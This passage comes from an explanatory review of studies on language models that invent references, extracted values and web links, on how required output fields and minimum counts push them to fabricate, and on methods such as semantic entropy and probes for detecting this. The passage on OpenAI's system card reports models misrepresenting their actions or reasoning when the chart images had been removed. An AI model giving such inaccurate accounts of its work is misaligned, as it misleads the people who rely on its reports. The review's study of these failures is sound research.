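| Title | 45.8% | 40.2% | 52.7% | 34.1% |
| Year | 43.0% | 40.6% | 45.5% | 33.6% |
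| DOI | 54.9% | 53.5% | 32.6% | 20.4% |
| Everything | 10.5% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 1.9% |

All nine models made the most errors on authors. For most of them, the DOI was the next least accurate field, followed by the journal or conference. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then dropped sharply. The models seem to start with the papers they have memorized best and keep producing references after those run out. Citation style made no measurable difference, which makes sense if models learn the formats easily but get the facts wrong.

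Oddly, Qwen2.5-32B got the DOI right more often than the title. Chen and colleagues suggest that it memorized unusually many identifiers. The method may also contribute, because the check starts from the DOI, so a working DOI that belongs to another paper might pass while the title fails.

Niimi's results help explain why author lists are so hard to get right. GPT-4.1 learned titles and first authors fairly early, but it rarely got the coauthors right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, so knowing the first author was not enough when the whole list had to match. People often mention a paper by its title or first author, but the full list of names appears in few places besides reference lists.

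When a model guesses the missing parts of a reference, it can take them from other real papers. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for work on a method of customer analysis and got a chimeric reference. Some of the authors came from one real study, the start of the title from a second and the journal from a third. The model invented the rest of the title and the numbers.

Models can fabricate references even when the real papers are famous. GPT-4.1 attributed "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Ian Goodfellow and coauthors and dated it to 2023. Goodfellow's group published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, the latter of which has over 19,000 citations. Neither title includes "A Review and New Perspectives", which sounds like the subtitle of a survey article. Niimi suggests that the model merges records when several well-known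 papers share authors and have similar titles.

Unlike the other parts of a reference, the year was no more accurate for famous papers than for obscure ones. Niimi thinks GPT-4.1 picks a typical year for the subject. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. In all four errors Niimi discusses involving well-cited papers, the model gave the year as 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022.

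### What web search changes

These tests mostly measure memory, but many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Xu and colleagues turned on search and also instructed the models to reason step by step, and found no consistent effect on fabrication. Because they changed both at once, the effect of search alone is unclear.

Newer models with search rarely invent a work outright. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a test by Shin and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 cardiology reviews. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against the medical database PubMed and found problems in 11.5 percent of GPT-5.5's, 29.2 percent of Claude's and 29.6 percent of Gemini's. Only 0.6 percent of these problems were pure fabrications, which is fewer than 2 in every 1,000 references. Search is the most likely reason,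 though the summary includes no test of the same models without it.

In 77 percent of the problem cases, the reference had a valid PubMed identifier that led to a different article. The paper named in the reference may well support the claim, and someone would have to read it to find out. The wrong identifier alone therefore does not justify Yesil Science's description of these cases as real papers cited for claims they never made.

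Models can also invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten search-enabled systems. Between 5 and 18 percent did not work. Some of these pages had existed and since disappeared, so Rao and colleagues looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They classed dead links with no archived copy as hallucinated, and these made up 3 to 13 percent of all links. The archive is incomplete, so a few may have been real pages that it never saved.

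Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Google's had the highest rate of hallucinated links, 13.3 percent, while OpenAI's had 3.5 percent. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent cites only pages it has opened, whereas Google's may blend the addresses of several pages, but they could not inspect either system. A source cited with an invented address may still exist at a different one.

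Even when the link works, the page may not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that wrote reports with citations using web search. For the commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. GPT-5.4 had no broken links, yet fewer than half of its citations supported the claim.

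When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were on topic. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine.

The researchers used a model to judge the citations and calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions. Their measure is strict. The model failed citations in uncertain cases, and if a citation came at the end of a passage, the page had to support the earlier uncited sentences too, though the writer may not have meant the source to cover all of them. The exact percentages are therefore debatable, but strictness alone would not explain why support fell so much as the number of searches increased.

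Some AI systems still invent references even when they can search. Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, compared six AI systems that produce medical research papers and found that they hallucinated 2.9 to 36.8 percent of their references, depending on the system.

### Why published papers contain fewer inventions

Tests like these are good for comparing conditions. If the same model gets the same questions and only the wording changes, a large difference probably comes from the wording. The absolute rates apply much less well to other tests. Naser and Xu and colleagues both tested DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek's rate was 28.9 percent in Naser's test and 14.2 percent in the other, while Llama's rose from 33.5 to 45.8 percent. The topics, prompts and matching rules all differed. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so a reference with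 a real title and invented authors passed, whereas Chen and colleagues would have marked the authors wrong.

The rates are also a poor guide to how many invented references reach print. Xu and colleagues found that about half of their generated references were invalid, but when they checked 56,381 conference papers, only 1.07 percent contained at least one invalid reference. The tests count every reference the model produces, whereas most authors find many of their references without a chatbot, and some check or discard the ones it suggests.

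The tests also make it hard for a model to give fewer references or none. Naser asked models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that could recall only three had to break one instruction or the other, while an author who knows of only three papers can cite just those.

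## Experiments: models asked to extract values from documents

Extracting a value looks easier than recalling a reference, because the document is in the prompt and the model only has to find the right number and copy it. Researchers want to use models this way for systematic reviews, which collect the results of all the studies on a question, and companies want to use them for invoices, contracts and forms. The task becomes harder when the document does not contain the number.

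### One form, five kinds of failure

A reviewer might give a model the report of a blood pressure trial and a form with four fields for the treatment group: the number of people analysed, their mean systolic pressure after 12 weeks, the standard deviation (SD) at 12 weeks, which measures how widely individual readings spread around the mean, and the number of dropouts. According to the report, 64 people joined the group, 4 dropped out and the researchers analysed the other 60. Their mean pressure was 152 mmHg at the start, with an SD of 14, then 143 after six weeks and 138 after 12. The report omits the SD at 12 weeks and doesn't include enough information to calculate it. The correct entries are 60, 138, an explicit blank and 4.

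The model could get this form wrong in five ways:

| Failure | What the model enters | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No number of dropouts | 4 dropouts |
| Misreading | A mean of 133 | A mean of 138 |
| Right number, wrong field | 64 people analysed | 64 joined, 60 analysed |
| Wrong unit or time point | A mean of 143 | 143 at six weeks |
| Invention | An SD of 15 | No SD at 12 weeks |

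Anyone who opens the report can explain every row except the last, though some entries are ambiguous. If the model enters an SD of 14, the output alone doesn't show whether it copied the figure from the start of the trial or produced a likely number that happens to match.

An invented SD is also hard to spot. Suppose the reviewer's software rejects any SD below 5 or above 30 mmHg. This range check catches a misplaced decimal point that turns 14 into 1.4 or 140, but an invented 15 passes. The model produces 15 because numbers like it are common in reports of blood pressure trials, and the range check accepts 15 for the same reason. If a trial's patients were unusual, the invented SD can even look more normal than the real one. Catching it requires going back to the report, for example by extracting the data twice, searching for a quoted passage or doing arithmetic on related figures.

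The invented standard deviation (SD) then affects the result of a meta-analysis, which pools several studies and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones. In the simplest version, the weight of a single group's mean is n/SD², where n is the number of people. With 60 people and an invented SD of 15, the weight is 60/225, or 0.27. If the true SD was 21, the weight should be 60/441, or 0.14, so the invented value roughly doubles the trial's weight.

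### Why omission and invention need separate scores

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 35 PDF documents, including credit agreements, résumés and company filings. Models must return the contents as JSON, which pairs field names with values. The scoring rules distinguish between fields that are present with a value, null (explicitly empty), or missing from the output. Leaving out a field whose value is in the document counts as an omission, while supplying a value when the correct entry is null counts as a hallucination.

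An omitted dropout figure leaves a gap that a reviewer can notice and fill, but an invented standard deviation goes into the analysis as if it were data. Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. A model told to leave a field blank whenever it is unsure will probably invent less and omit more, and a single accuracy score might not change.

The three states do not identify every invented value. If the mean of 138 is illegible in a scan and the model makes up 133, the reference still contains a value, so ExtractBench counts the 133 as an inaccurate answer, not a hallucination. Ferguson and colleagues' main results do not separate the two kinds of error either, because they are pass rates, which count the fields a model got right. The six models returned no valid JSON in 103 of 210 attempts, and none returned valid JSON for any of the seven company filings, which had 369 fields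 each.

An unrelated benchmark from the software company LlamaIndex, by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), is also called *ExtractBench*. It covers 370 business documents and ranks the company's product first. If a model leaves out a field, Zhang and colleagues treat its answer as null and give credit if the field really is blank. But for single fields, missing a real value lowers the score just as much as inventing one, so guessing can raise it, as in most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed. Zhang and colleagues say that models characteristically fail on dense forms by inventing values for blank fields, but readers cannot tell from the combined score how often this happens. On long documents, the commercial models often stopped partway through a list. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9 percent on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9 percent on those of more than 50.

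### Tests on research papers

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, counted the kinds of error separately. They gave three models 36 studies of sepsis treatment and had each model fill in 504 cells of background information, such as study design and participants, and 208 cells of outcomes, such as deaths. Two reviewers compared the answers with data that people had extracted for a Japanese treatment guideline. The team ran the extraction in 2024, so the models are now old.

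Averaged over three sessions, the models filled in 82 to 92 percent of background cells without error. For outcomes, the figure ranged from 28 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a background cell passed if about 80 percent of its information was right, while an outcome had to have the right numbers. The table shows the main errors in the first session, with the basic prompt:

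| | Background: missing | Background: incorrect | Background: fabricated | Outcomes: missing | Outcomes: incorrect | Outcomes: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 46 | 21 | 2 | 62 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 15 | 17 | 1 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 | 26 | 11 | 136 | 5 | 1 |

The models fabricated 19 of 2,136 cells, or 0.9 percent. Gemini did worst on outcomes because it left out 136 of the 208 values, but it fabricated only one. Claude did best and fabricated two. The differences in accuracy on outcomes therefore mostly reflect how many cells each model skipped.

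Oami and colleagues also asked the models to find problems in their first answers and improve them. This raised Gemini's accuracy on outcomes from 28 to 63 percent, mainly because Gemini left out fewer values. The other two models' accuracy changed little.

The low fabrication rate is limited evidence that the model rarely invents values. Oami and colleagues define fabricated data as false data "considered to be hallucinations", so the reviewers had to judge whether each wrong number came from a misreading or was invented. The rate is also calculated over all cells, including those whose values the studies reported. If only a few values were absent from the studies, a model could invent most of those and still fabricate less than 1 percent overall.

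*Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a study at the UK Health Security Agency, used a clearer definition, counting a hallucination only if the data came from nowhere in the article. The researchers tested the open model Llama 3-70B on 173 fields from 24 public health studies. Two fields (1.2 percent) contained hallucinations, and the model failed to extract data for eight (4.6 percent). Another 37 (21 percent) had major errors, a category that includes listing interventions or outcomes the study never evaluated. Some of those could reasonably count as inventions too, so even this definition is open to dispute.

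### Stated confidence and the option to abstain

Newer models are fairly accurate when a paper states the answer outright. In *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, Simsa, Buts and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 43 papers in network psychometrics, a field that maps how symptoms or feelings influence one another. The models extracted 18 items per paper and could write "check" instead of guessing. The share of correct answers ranged from 79.6 percent for GPT-5 mini to 91.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all models, 98.1 percent of the answers about sample size were correct, but only 72.6 percent of those about the software packages used to estimate the networks.

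GPT-5 mini had the lowest accuracy partly because it wrote "check" instead of answering in 11 percent of cases. It gave wrong answers in 9.3 percent of cases, compared with 10.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked well above it on accuracy. The models did not always abstain when they needed to. They wrote "check" for 16.6 percent of the questions about whether a paper's code was public, but never for the questions about software packages, where 27.4 percent of answers were wrong.

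Each model also rated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 1, and every model's average rating was above 0.9. To test whether the ratings distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, Simsa and colleagues calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ratings 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77, GPT-5 mini 0.56 and the other three between 0.62 and 0.67. The ratings can therefore help a reviewer decide which answers to check first, at least with the better models, but answers with high ratings still need checking.

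People had also made some of the mistakes. When most of the models disagreed with the human-coded reference data, the team checked the paper again. They did this for 65 cells and corrected the reference data in about 31 percent of them.

Rewording the prompts improved accuracy in a smaller test of an older model. Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, asked GPT-4 for six facts about each of ten papers that modelled the spread of COVID-19. They tried up to seven versions of each prompt, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.3 percent with the first versions to 71.7 percent with the last. Several of the rewrites told GPT-4 not to infer anything and to answer "unspecified" if the paper did not name its type of model. Because the team refined the prompts on the same ten papers it used for scoring,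 accuracy would probably be lower on new papers.

With the last set of prompts, GPT-4 got 28 of 30 explicit facts right, such as where a study took place. It also made 30 judgements about how the papers treated human behaviour, which were classifications rather than numbers, and got only half of them right. Of the 15 wrong judgements, 8 reported a topic that the researchers had found no mention of, such as compliance with public health rules, and only 3 missed a topic that was there.

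### When the value is missing

None of these tests deliberately removed a value to see what the model would do. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated review of 117 publications, found several reports that missing or implied information leads to hallucinations. In one study, models made up numbers of participants and guessed other details of trials. In another, models that had been further trained on randomized trials, which assign treatments by chance, were given other kinds of study and filled in the sort of details a randomized trial would have. These reports show that missing information can lead models to invent details, but they don't establish how often this happens.

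The format of the answer may add to the problem. Software that processes extracted data usually needs it in fixed fields, and a developer can make a field required. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested whether this pushes models to invent. In the main experiment, 13 models had to describe the public reaction to 40 social media posts. Each post came with counts of likes and replies, but without the text of any reply, so any specific claim about people's opinions was a fabrication. The models answered in prose, in a JSON form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null, or in a JSON form whose fields all required an answer. The table shows how often they fabricated a reaction:

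| | Prose | Form with a way to abstain | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The clearest case is GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction when answering in prose but always invented one when the fields were required. The required form left a model only two options, to make something up or to break the format. Claude Haiku broke the format and explained in prose why it could not fill in the form.

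Usman's summary that required fields drove ten of the 13 models to 100 percent fabrication makes the effect sound more general than it is. Nine of the ten were open models that had already fabricated in at least 65 percent of their prose answers, so required fields could raise their rates by at most 35 points. It is more worrying that most of these nine kept fabricating when they could have entered "insufficient evidence". Usman also ran five of them with software that blocks any token that would break the format. In 203 trials where "insufficient evidence" was available, they never entered it in the three fields that described the reaction.

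Firmly telling the models not to infer people's feelings did not reliably help either. In an earlier version of the test, this instruction had reduced fabrication in prose from 39 to 4 percent. When the output had required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5.

The type of field matters too. In a second experiment, the models processed customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to pick the customer's mood from a fixed list and did so in all 20 trials. It also had to quote the customer, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A field that accepts only numbers doesn't allow such a remark, so a required SD could be as risky as the fixed list. However, Usman did not test numerical fields, and choosing a mood is not quite the same as inventing an SD, because a model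 could reasonably guess that a customer who has already called three times is frustrated.

With a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly. Required fields do no harm when the document contains the answers.

### Filling the gap with real text

Usman's inputs contained nothing the models could truthfully enter. Most documents, however, contain plenty of nearly relevant text that a model can use to fill a gap. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested this by asking eight open models to list all the items of a certain kind in 558 real documents, such as emails, receipts and job advertisements. Some prompts included a form that set a minimum number of items. When a document held fewer items than the minimum, 55.4 percent of lists had too many entries, compared with 34.5 percent when the prompt set no minimum.

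One email contained a single request, about how someone divided their working time, but the form required at least three requests. The model Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Most of the extra entries in the experiment were also real text from the document that did not belong in the list.

Barali and Paudel cite two earlier audits with similar results. On four extraction tasks, at most 4.3 percent of GPT-4's errors were text that did not appear in the input. In an audit of reports on computer security threats, only 1.2 percent of the wrongly extracted items had no support in the report, while about two thirds were real names or terms from the wrong context. In the blood pressure trial, a model pushed to fill in the missing SD might well copy the 14 from the start of the trial. That value would be real but from the wrong time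 point, and it would distort the meta-analysis in the same way as an invented one.

Two remedies helped only partly. Telling the models to list all available items if there were fewer than the minimum removed the increase on average, but the models then missed more real items. When software enforced the minimum, allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced the share of padded lists from 90.1 to 51.0 percent. Some extraction software returns answers that break the form's rules to the model with an error message. With Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the share of padded lists from 10 to 69 percent.

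Enforcing a format may also make correct values harder to extract. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their experiment with the providers' own enforcement features, GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9 to 70.0 percent. They suspect that keeping to the format leaves the model less capacity to process the document and stops it from skipping difficult sections. The pass rates do not show how much of the drop came from invented values.

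### When there is no source at all

In the extreme case, a model is asked about a document it never received. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report released with the model, describes a test based on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. The testers removed all the images and counted the responses in which the model misrepresented its actions or reasoning. The rate was 87 percent for o3, an earlier model, and 9 percent for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

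OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, including some with missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The improvement is real, but the test closely resembles the training. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer, where GPT-5 declined 53 percent and o3 44 percent. Training a model to notice that a whole image is missing may therefore be less helpful for noticing a single missing number in an otherwise complete table.

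OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to make up answers about missing images. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of abstaining. This is much the same conflict as in Usman's required fields, but with numbers. GPT-5.2 is now a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

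Speech recognition had a similar problem earlier. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes recordings by generating text one token at a time, as a language model does. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested it on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects speech and language. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often with speakers who paused for longer, leaving more of the recording without speech.

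A machine can also produce clean but false numbers without generating any text. In 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox scanners were changing digits in the documents they copied. On one building plan, rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres all came out as 14.13. To save space, the scanners stored one image of a small patch of the page and reused it wherever another patch looked similar enough, which sometimes replaced one digit with another. The false digits looked sharp because they were copies of real digits from the same page.

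The Xerox errors were as hard to spot as an invented standard deviation, but they were ordinary errors. Each false digit replaced a real one on the paper, and engineers could trace it to a particular step in the compression, so Xerox could fix the fault with a software update that turned off that step. A language model produces an invented standard deviation through the same process that produces its correct answers, so there is no separate step to turn off.

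## Experiments: judging truth without opening the source

A range check accepts an invented standard deviation of 15 because 15 is a normal value for a blood pressure trial. Similarly, someone who judges a reference by its appearance can accept a fabricated one. Opening every source takes time, so people instead consider whether an item looks right, whether the model repeats it when asked again, or whether other models give it too. Researchers have tested several of these shortcuts, and a short calculation helps in interpreting the results.

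### Why looking right is weak evidence

A check is informative only if true and false items pass it at different rates. Suppose, as an illustration, that 50 of 1,000 references (5 percent) are fabricated. A reader accepts every reference that looks right, which means 98 percent of the real ones and 90 percent of the fabricated ones. Then 931 real and 45 fabricated references pass. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a reference is fabricated even though it passed, by dividing the fabricated references that pass by all those that pass:

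45 / (45 + 931) = 4.6 percent.

The chance that a reference was fabricated was 5 percent before the reader looked, so looking has barely changed it. A second check might pass 97 percent of the real references but only 10 percent of the fabricated ones. About 922 real and 5 fabricated references would pass, and the chance that a passing reference is fabricated would fall to 0.5 percent. Both checks pass real references at almost the same rate, but the second is better because it stops most of the fabricated ones.

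Looking for oddities works better on ordinary errors than on fabrications. A typo can turn a mean age of 61 into 611. A language model picks each token because it fits, so its inventions pass about as often as real items do. They could pass more often, since real references include strange titles and journals the reader has never heard of. If a reader accepted 98 percent of the fabricated references but only 95 percent of the real ones, the chance that an accepted reference was fabricated would rise slightly, to 5.1 percent.

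When fabrications are rare, even a good check mostly flags real references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) originally reported a rate of 17 percent for 50 survey papers about language models, but this came from software errors in extracting and classifying the references. The corrected rate was about 0.14 percent. At that rate, 100,000 references would include 140 fabricated ones. The better check in the example would flag 126 of them, along with about 3,000 real references, so its precision, the share of flagged references that are fabricated, would be 4 percent.

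### What readers go by

The most direct experiment would ask people to sort real references or values from invented ones without looking anything up. Such experiments seem to be rare, so there are no good measurements to replace the 98 and 90 percent in the example.

How often readers miss a fabrication probably depends on the model that produced it. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025) found that Copilot's fabricated references followed a repetitive pattern that was fairly easy to spot at a glance. ChatGPT and Gemini tended to combine real names or titles with invented details, which made their fabrications much harder to notice.

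Even a reference that looks suspicious in hindsight can get past reviewers. A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the Journal of Software Engineering. Xu and colleagues could not find the cited article in any major database and pointed to the generic names as a sign of fabrication. But real people have such names too, and the names look more suspicious once a search has failed.

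In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations led to web pages relevant to the answer, and for others, to pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

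The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 percent). For the rest, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one, so most of the added trust must have come from the mere presence of a number. When participants hovered over random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

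Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less, but this is only a correlation, and Ding and colleagues expected doubtful people to check more often. They also seem to have treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The experiment did not measure whether the trust was deserved, because nobody graded the answers, and even the relevant pages were search results found after ChatGPT had written its answer.

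In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's trust in models' answers with the answers' accuracy. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Most participants lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice questions, so they had to rely on the explanation. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

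The researchers chose questions across the full range of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. People used to chatbots doing better would overestimate accuracy on such a set, so the size of the error may not carry over to everyday use. The choice of questions is less likely to account for the effect of length, which comes from comparing different explanations.

The overconfidence shrank when the explanations began with wording that matched the model's internal confidence, such as an admission of doubt. This remedy is harder to apply to references because their format has no place for doubt. A chatbot therefore prints a guessed reference in the same form as one it has memorized well.

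### What authors and reviewers say they check

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, mostly in computer science, and analysed 94 responses. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 41 percent said they came across invented references often or very often, and about 87 percent said they would verify a reference from an AI tool even if it looked perfect. Yet 41.5 percent of all respondents admitted to copying references in BibTeX, a machine-readable format, without checking them.

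Rao and colleagues call this a "verification gap", but the two answers do not necessarily conflict. One question was about references suggested by AI and the other about entries copied from the internet, and most respondents got their reference details from Google Scholar. Someone could reasonably trust Google Scholar more than a chatbot. But people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, so the true share who verify AI references is probably below 87 percent. Of the AI users, 17 percent said they had cited a paper that an AI tool suggested without reading it.

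Reviewers seem to catch few invented references. Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 77 percent did not check references thoroughly and 80 percent had never suspected a submission of containing fake ones. This would make sense if invented references look normal, since reviewers usually look up only what seems odd. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and the respondents volunteered.

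### Judging the text of a reference

A program can detect statistical differences that a reader would miss. Naser trained one to separate verified references from hallucinated ones without looking anything up, using 27 features of the text such as the number of authors, the length of the title and the year. The best version had an AUC of 0.876, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

No single feature performed nearly as well. The best was the year, with an AUC of 0.62, because hallucinated references tended to have more recent dates. They also listed slightly fewer authors (an average of 1.81, compared with 2.07 for verified references), and only 5 percent contained "et al.", compared with 22 percent of verified references. These differences would not help a reader much, since many real papers are recent and have one or two authors.

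The program did worse on models it had not been trained on. When Naser trained it on nine models and tested it on the tenth, the AUC averaged 0.834 but was only 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. This test is more realistic because new models come out every few months.

The labels were also unreliable. Most of Naser's "hallucinated" references probably pointed to real papers, so the program learned to detect inaccurate references at least as much as invented ones. Many of the verified references probably came from lists of candidate papers that some prompts included. If those lists had a recognizable style, the program may partly have learned to tell copied references from remembered ones, which would not help with a chatbot that had no list to copy from.

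An extracted value gives such a program even less to work with. A reference has an author, a title, a journal, a year and perhaps a DOI, which may be inconsistent with one another, but a number such as 15 has no such details to compare.

### Asking for the references again

When many names fit about equally well, a model that picks one will probably pick a different one next time. Databases confirmed 28.6 percent of the references that a model gave in only one of Naser's three runs, compared with 88.9 percent of those it gave in two or three. Agreement between models was an even better sign that a reference was real. Databases confirmed 16.5 percent of the titles that only one model gave, 87.4 percent of those that two models gave and 95.6 percent of those that three or more gave.

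These differences may be exaggerated, again because of the candidate lists. Models that choose from the same list will often agree, and the papers they choose will usually be real, whatever the models have memorized. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54 percent of the titles that either of them gave, by far the most of any pair, while most pairs shared 15 to 25 percent. The two models come from the same developer, but they also gave so few references that most may have come from the lists.

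Xu and colleagues found the same pattern without candidate lists by measuring how much a model repeated itself when it got the same request several times. 100 real references from GPT-5 would include about 49 different titles, while 100 invented ones would include about 96. DeepSeek repeated its invented references more often, with about 77 different titles per 100. Repetition is therefore good evidence that a reference is real, but how good depends on the model.

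### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Comparing titles is easy because a title has one correct wording. Most answers can be worded in many ways, so a program that compared them word for word would find disagreement everywhere. The semantic entropy method that Farquhar and colleagues developed groups the answers by meaning first. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten.
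2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. A second language model or a specialized program decides this.
3. Calculate how evenly the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, p is the share of answers in a group and the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p,

summed over all groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If six of them give KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib and four give KRAS G12D, H is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30, the maximum. A user or program can then distrust answers above some cut-off.

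Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, biology, arithmetic and other subjects. It predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model how likely its answer was to be true scored 0.698. The models were small and are now old, but semantic entropy does not depend on a particular model. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a comparison of detectors, still includes the method.

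The method can group answers incorrectly. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both are right, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer. A more serious problem is that the method can miss errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0 and the answer isn't flagged. A model that fills in a missing standard deviation by copying the 14 from the start of the trial may well do so every time.

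Heavy computation is another drawback, since the model has to answer every question about ten times. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the entropy with less computation, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates it from the model's internal activity instead of from repeated answers.

### Questioning a model about its own references

Users who doubt a reference often ask the chatbot whether it is real, as a New York lawyer did with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, compared this approach with a less direct one borrowed from police interviews. Detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions, because people who are inventing a story find it harder to agree on details than to say yes.

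The researchers had each of six models generate 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and counted a title as hallucinated if a web search for its exact wording found nothing. They then asked the same model about each title in two ways. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the work existed and counted the yeses. In the indirect method, they asked who had written it in three separate conversations and measured how much the lists of authors overlapped. In the paper's example, a model answered yes when asked whether "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but named three authors in one conversation and two completely different ones in another.

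For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better than asking outright. For GPT-4, the two methods did about equally well, with AUCs of 0.878 and up to 0.887, and combining them worked better than either alone. Neither worked well on the three weakest models. Agrawal and colleagues describe their methods as impractically expensive and note that looking up references in an index would be more accurate.

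Asking about authors fails when the title points to an obvious candidate. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors. They wrote a real book called "Introduction to Operations Research". The method also fails on real works whose authors the model has not memorized. Niimi's results for GPT-4.1 suggest that this is common for all but the most cited papers.

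GPT-4's success at answering the direct question does little to vindicate the lawyer, because the researchers asked it ten times and used the share of yeses as a score, and a single yes is weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models once each about 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with web search turned on. On average, the models accepted 30 percent of the valid references and 54 percent of the invalid ones. By Bayes' rule, a model's approval raised the chance that a reference was invalid from 50 to 64 percent.

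Most models did worse than chance. Only ERNIE 4.5 judged more than half of the 100 references correctly, and it did so by rejecting 94 of them, including 44 valid ones. The low scores may partly reflect how the test was set up. The references came from a manual review of published papers that focused on references the team's software had failed to match, so the valid ones may have been unusually obscure or badly formatted. The team also used the models through an outside service, so the search setting may not have worked fully.

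### Signals inside the model

Developers and users of open models can also examine the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B. They gave the model references it had written, recorded its internal activity at each part of a reference, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from this activity whether that part was right. They tested the probes on topics they had not used for training.

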